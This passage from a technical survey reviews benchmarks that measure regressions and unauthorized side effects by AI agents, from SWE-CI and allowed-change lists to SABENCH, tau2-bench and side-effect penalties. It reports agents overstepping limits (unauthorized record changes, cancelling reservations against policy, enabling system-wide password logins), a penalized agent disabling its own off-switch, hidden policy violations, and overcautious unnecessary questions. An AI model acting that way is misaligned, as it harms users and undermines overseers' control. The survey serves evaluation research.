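*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied longer stretches of development with earlier models. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent starts from an old version of a real Python project and works towards a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. The later version's test suite defines the goal.

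Two agents, normally running on the same model, work together for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the architect reads the failing tests and writes down at most five urgent requirements, and the programmer edits the code to meet them. Neither agent may run the tests. An outside system runs them after each round.

Most of the 20 models in the study got through fewer than 25% of tasks without breaking a test that had been passing in any round. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than 50% of tasks. In BOBA-Bench, between 57% and 77% of attempts were free of regressions.

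Newer models are one likely reason for the difference. Another may be that the programmer in SWE-CI had no way to check its work before handing it over, while the agents in BOBA-Bench nearly always ran some tests. The SWE-CI projects were also more established, so they probably had more existing behaviour that could break. They had at least three years of maintenance and more than 500 GitHub stars, compared with a median of 46 stars in BOBA-Bench.

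Strong models often finished early, while weak ones used all 20 rounds, so they had more chances to break something. Part of the best models' advantage may therefore come from stopping sooner, not from making safer edits.

Chen and colleagues also designed a score that rewards progress which lasts. After each round i, they compute a value aᵢ. It is 0 if as many tests pass as at the start, and 1 if the code has reached the level of the later version. It is negative if fewer tests pass than at the start, down to −1 if none do. The score is a weighted average over N rounds:

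score = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

With γ = 1, every round counts equally. With a larger γ, later rounds count for more. Suppose one agent makes quick progress and then breaks part of it, while another starts slowly and keeps improving:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Score with γ = 1 | Score with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Agent B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

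Agent A is slightly ahead when all rounds count equally, and Agent B is well ahead when later rounds count for more. Among real models, GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax fell in the rankings as a higher γ gave later rounds more weight, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose.

The score depends only on the total number of passing tests, so it doesn't change if a round fixes ten tests and breaks ten others. A reader who cares about regressions also needs the regression-free share.

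Chen and colleagues also report that, in later rounds, regressions became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models and smaller for 11 of the 20. Both counts are close to half, so they are weak evidence of a general trend, and they are compatible with the steady failure rate in BOBA-Bench.

### Real projects and the missing human baseline

All these rates come from benchmarks. There is much less evidence from real projects, and it mostly measures something other than regressions. Patel and colleagues cite several large analyses of GitHub that found more duplicated code and more churn (code that developers soon rewrite) as AI assistants spread. Some of that rewriting may repair regressions, but much of it could be ordinary revision.

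Rejected pull requests aren't a good measure of breakage either. A maintainer may reject a contribution because it is badly written or because nobody wanted the feature. In METR's review of patches that had passed the tests, maintainers apparently rarely gave damage to other code as their main reason for rejection. Regressions that a project merges are even harder to count, because people may not notice them until months later, when they are difficult to trace to one change.

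None of these studies gave the same requests to human developers under the same conditions, so they don't show whether a regression rate of 1.3% or 2.8% per request is better or worse than a competent programmer's. People do cause regressions, such as the 19 that Testora found in merged pull requests.

The developers' original changes can't serve as a baseline for comparison, because the benchmarks use those changes to decide which tests count. In BOBA-Bench, the developers' patches pass every required test by construction. By the 20th request, those patches had made 24.5% of the earlier requests' tests obsolete. The grader no longer required those tests, whether or not the developers had meant to change the behaviour they checked.

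A fair comparison between agents and developers would require developers to work through the same chains without seeing the hidden tests. This would be expensive because each chain covers 20 requests and typically adds more than 2,000 lines of code. A company could make a rougher comparison from its own records by running the same P2P tests on agents' and people's changes of similar size in the same parts of the code.

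## Checking side effects outside the codebase

Agents also delete files, send messages and edit customer records, and few of these actions come with tests like the ones a software project builds up. The two-set method still works if a grader can compare a system's records before and after the agent's work. It works less well when an action leaves no record or affects people outside the system.

### The vase in the way

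AI safety researchers were studying side effects before coding agents existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in its way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on the box. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to list every possible disruption.

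One alternative is a general penalty for changing the environment. In the version by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent's total reward at each step is

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the agent has moved things from some baseline, and β sets how much that matters. The penalty should be large enough to make a robot walk around the vase, but small enough to let a cooking robot break eggs for an omelette.

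The choice of baseline matters because other people and processes also change things. In one simulated test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. An agent whose baseline is the starting state, which seems a natural choice, takes the dish off the belt because the customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change.

Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone, but it fails another test, in which it earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to match the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the projected effects of each action, including delayed ones, with those of doing nothing at that step.

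Their measure of distance, relative reachability, is

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states s, and R measures how easily the agent can reach s, on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is 1 when the agent can reach s and 0 when it can't, d is the share of states that the agent has put out of reach. Suppose a room contains ten vases that the agent can break but not repair, which gives 1,024 combinations of whole and broken vases. Breaking one vase rules out half of them, so d = 0.5. Breaking all ten gives d = 0.999, so the first vase accounts for about half of the total penalty.

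Attainable utility preservation, by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, instead measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Here Qᵢ is the reward the agent could still expect if it pursued goal i from then on. Suppose three such goals are worth 10, 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing, and breaking the vase reduces the second to 2. The penalty is 4, so with λ = 0.67 the agent loses 0.67 × 4/20 ≈ 0.13.

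The other goals can be random. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent a side effect that nobody had specified. One version of the agent still disabled its own off-switch, because its penalty measured effects only one step ahead. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended the method to larger simulated worlds with a single random goal. But *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the original method has no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm.

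P2P tests take the opposite approach and check specific conditions that must stay true. A failed test shows what broke, without anyone having to choose a penalty weight. The reference fix also determines which old behaviour had to change. But P2P tests miss anything that nobody thought to test, which is the problem the general penalties were meant to solve.

### Comparing the records before and after

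In a database, a program can check for side effects by comparing every record. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark with simulated apps and people, is an early example of this approach. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of unauthorized changes by agents, reports that AppWorld runs unit tests on the final state of the apps and also checks for unexpected modifications.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, describe this kind of check in detail. Their 224 tasks use copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. Grading works like this:

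1. Start a fresh copy of the service with a fixed set of records.
2. Save all the tables in its database.
3. Give the agent the request and let it work.
4. Save the tables again, and list every record that the agent added, deleted or changed.
5. Check that the list contains each required change.
6. Ignore fields that change by themselves, such as the time of the last update.
7. If any other change remains on the list, fail the agent.

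Step 5 corresponds to the F2P tests, and step 7 to the P2P tests. Step 7 is stricter than an ordinary P2P set because it covers every record without anyone having to write a test for each one. The nine models passed between 29% (Llama 4 Scout) and 76% (DeepSeek V3.2) of the tasks. A pass rate alone doesn't show whether an agent failed because it did too little or too much.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had used a simpler rule for customer service agents. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle or change a flight. Each task has only one correct outcome, and the final database must match it exactly, so the agent fails if any extra change remains at the end. Comparing the whole database also checks unrelated records, although Pysklo and colleagues say that τ-bench doesn't check them. GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks and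 35% of the airline tasks. A year later, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported 54% on the airline tasks for Claude Opus 4.1 and 30% for GPT-5.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored lower on the airline tasks than an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an idle agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. It passes so many airline tasks because the correct response is often to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. Errors and ambiguities in the airline tasks also lowered the scores. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) estimate that these flaws reduced the measured consistency of frontier agents by nearly 50%.

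Later benchmarks differ in how they treat extra changes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final records with a correct version in all 507 of its business tasks, and detects duplicates and edits to unrelated records. *LoWAgent* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, checks for unintended changes only in tasks that imply nothing else should change. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) counts a task as successful if the agent's changes include all the required ones, which is equivalent to grading a patch on F2P tests alone.

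### Cancelling one meeting

Suppose a shop manager tells an agent, "Cancel this Thursday's stock meeting." The meeting is weekly and has three attendees, one from a supplier. The calendar program notifies attendees when someone cancels a meeting.

The F2P conditions are false before the agent starts and true after a correct cancellation:

- The calendar shows this Thursday's stock meeting as cancelled.
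- The manager's calendar shows that hour as free.

The P2P conditions are true both before and after:

- All later stock meetings are still in the calendar, with the same times and attendees.
- The manager's other meetings this Thursday are the same as before.

The allowed-change list has three entries, and any other change fails the agent:

- The status of this Thursday's stock meeting changes from scheduled to cancelled.
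- The calendar program updates the time of the last edit.
- The program sends each of the three attendees one cancellation notice.

Here is how the three checks deal with five mistakes:

| What the agent does | F2P conditions | P2P conditions | Allowed-change list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels next Thursday's meeting instead | caught | caught | caught |
| Cancels the whole series | missed | caught | caught |
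| Cancels the right meeting, but books a new one for Friday | missed | missed | caught |
| Cancels the right meeting, but e-mails the supplier the manager's private reason | missed | missed | caught if the comparison includes sent mail |
| Cancels the right meeting, but first opens a colleague's private notes | missed | missed | missed |

Another P2P condition could have ruled out new meetings, but somebody would have had to think of it. The allowed-change list catches the Friday meeting because that meeting isn't on the list. But the list can cause false alarms. If the calendar program also releases the meeting room and the list's author forgot to include that, every correct cancellation will fail. The author can avoid this by cancelling the meeting by hand in a copy of the calendar and recording what changes, much as a grader runs the reference fix to label tests.

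### How often agents make unauthorized changes

*Task Success Is Not Enough*, from October 2026, gives the most direct figures. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 tasks involving e-mail, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of permitted changes. Eleven models attempted every task once, and 15.2% of the 2,211 runs included a change outside the list. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

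The study also reports that 12.8% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorized change, but 192 of those 252 runs came from 45 tasks with ambiguous requests. One asks the agent to forward Alice's e-mail about a plan when two of her messages fit that description. The agent should ask which one, so any change counts as a violation. These tasks have no goal to achieve, and every run automatically counts as meeting it. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. Those runs are closer to a patch that passes its F2P tests but breaks a P2P test.

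It isn't always clear whether an unauthorized change is bad. In one task, the agent had to answer a client's complaint about a software fault, and four of the 11 models also added a comment to a linked internal ticket. Some managers would welcome that comment. Three people judged 106 possible changes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts, and they reached no clear majority on 28. They agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the other 78. The benchmark had flagged the remaining six, but most of the judges would have allowed them.

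An agent can also avoid unauthorized changes by doing very little. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest, but it asked an unnecessary question instead of acting in 17.3% of the clear tasks, more often than any other model. Every task in the benchmark includes traps, so its rates are probably higher than those in ordinary office work.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer service conversations on tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In 11.1% of all conversations without extra safeguards, the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, for instance by cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. The rate was 19.3% for airline tasks and 0.8% for retail tasks.

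Agents that operate a whole computer can do damage in more places. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models reword harmless tasks until an agent did something unsafe. In one case, an agent asked to set up a restricted account on a server turned on password logins for the whole system. The rewording led Claude 4.5 Haiku to behave harmfully in up to 72.5% of operating-system scenarios. The researchers kept adjusting the wording to find failures, so this figure does not estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong.

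### Actions that nobody can undo or rerun

A harness can test the same patch 20 times on fresh copies of the code, but a fresh copy doesn't undo a message already sent to a supplier. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a system exactly. Somebody must have recorded its full earlier state, the agent must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change.

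They drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. They placed 203 tools above the lowest class, which is meant for read-only actions, and 115 of those went into the least reversible class. These ratings are rough. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample of 148 with AI assistance, only 75 ratings stayed the same, and 67 tools moved to a less reversible class. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, also found that few systems can reverse effects outside themselves.

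Restoring a backup can cause new damage. If a colleague has edited a file since the agent changed it, putting back the old copy erases the colleague's work. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem with a database. Removing a table that the agent had created made the database look as it had before, but also deleted a row that somebody else had added in the meantime.

The best answer is to test the agent in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system where mistakes do no harm and every run can start from the same state. But a sandbox shows only the effects that its builders included. The copies in *Agent-Diff* leave out notifications, which may cause much of the harm when an agent cancels a whole series of meetings. MedAgentBench, a simulated health records system, is a more extreme case. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) notes that when an agent submits a change there, the program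 checks the format of the change and reports success without changing any records. Comparing the records before and after would therefore reveal no side effects, whatever the agent had ordered.

On a live system, a check after an irreversible action can't prevent harm, so somebody has to approve the action first. In an experiment on 115 SABENCH tasks, researchers told three models to ask before changing anything visible to outsiders or anything the user had not named. This reduced the share of runs with unauthorized changes by 52–71%, but it also lowered the share of runs that achieved the goal by 13 to 17 percentage points. Frequent approval requests also take up people's time. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rule to records of 1,209 harmless runs, it would have interrupted them 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run.

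Automatic approval saves effort, but it works only if the checker has the right information. Im had a language model check each change before it was made and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. In the cases Im traced, the checker rejected valid requests because it received a shortened record that left out details such as an order's status.

### A world that changes by itself

A live calendar, unlike the base version of a program, can change while an agent is working. If a colleague moves a meeting during the run, a grader who simply compares the calendar before and after will blame the agent. Requiring every other meeting to stay where it was also gives the agent a reason to move the colleague's meeting back, like the agent that took the sushi off the belt.

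A control run can solve much of this. The grader starts two identical copies of the calendar, replays the same outside events in both, and lets the agent work in only one. Then

side effects = changes with the agent − changes without it − allowed changes

This is the inaction baseline from the theory, used here to measure side effects rather than penalize them. If the outside events are partly random, the grader needs several control runs, for the same reason that flaky tests need reruns.

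Other people's reactions are harder to classify. Suppose the supplier receives the cancellation notice and postpones a delivery. The postponement appears only in the copy where the agent ran, and somebody has to decide whether it was a natural result of the manager's request. A live system has no second copy, but a log of which account made each change can at least separate the agent's edits from everyone else's.

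### Harm that leaves no trace at the end

If an agent cancels the whole series, notices the mistake and restores it exactly, the final calendar looks right, but the attendees have already received alarming messages. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in τ-bench, where an agent can pass after processing a return without the customer's confirmation. P2P tests on code have the same weakness because they check the finished patch, not what the agent did while writing it.

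An agent can also reach a correct result by luck. Im cites a study of airline tasks by Rabinovich and others (2026) in which 8–17% of the agents' changes were hidden policy violations, even though the final records were correct. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counted changes in successful runs that agents made without first doing a check the rules required, such as looking up a record. For a standard agent, these made up 25.4% of changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks. Most of them did no visible damage, but skipping the check could do harm when a record isn't what the agent assumed.

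The remedy is to grade the log of the agent's actions as well as the final state. SABENCH compares every successful change in the log with a list of permitted changes, so it detects an unpermitted change even if the agent later reversed it. The ToolSandbox benchmark checks for forbidden events during the task, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). Such a check could also catch the agent that opened a colleague's private notes, because the log can include what the agent read.

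Im found that using a language model to read the log, rather than writing rules, worked badly. Two people reviewed 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 forbidden changes. GPT-4.1 mini accepted at least ten of the 11, even with the full transcript. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted six. When given the company's policy, it caught all 11, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that the reviewers considered entirely correct.

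A simple rule caught all 11 without a language model. It checks only whether the task called for a change and whether the log contains one, so it can't distinguish a right change from a wrong one. It caught only 24 of the 53 conversations in which the reviewers found that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. It also depends on the benchmark's label for whether a change was needed, which a real service wouldn't have.

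### Nobody has written the list of what to preserve

A software project has P2P tests because its developers wrote them for their own use, often over many years. Nobody has written such tests for the shop's inbox or filing system. An allowed-change list is the best substitute, because its length depends on the request and not on how many things could go wrong. The list for the stock meeting has three entries, whether the calendar contains ten other meetings or 10,000.

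But somebody still has to write a list for each request. Benchmark designers do this in advance, while a manager who wants to cancel a meeting won't bother. A language model could draft the list before the agent starts, and the manager could check three lines much faster than a full log. The manager would need to check the draft because the model might misunderstand the request in the same way as the agent. For common requests, such as cancelling one meeting, the shop could reuse the list and change the date.

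The shop could also write a few P2P conditions that should hold after almost any request. For example, no file outside the working folder should disappear, and nobody's access rights should change. A condition that protects system-wide login settings would have caught the agent that turned on password logins. The shop can estimate how much these conditions miss by planting side effects in a sandbox and counting how many go undetected, as with planted faults in code.

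Lists of allowed changes are least practical on an ordinary computer, where programs constantly write temporary files, change their settings and install updates. To avoid false alarms, a grader has to ignore the folders where most of this happens, and an agent can then damage anything in those folders without failing the check.
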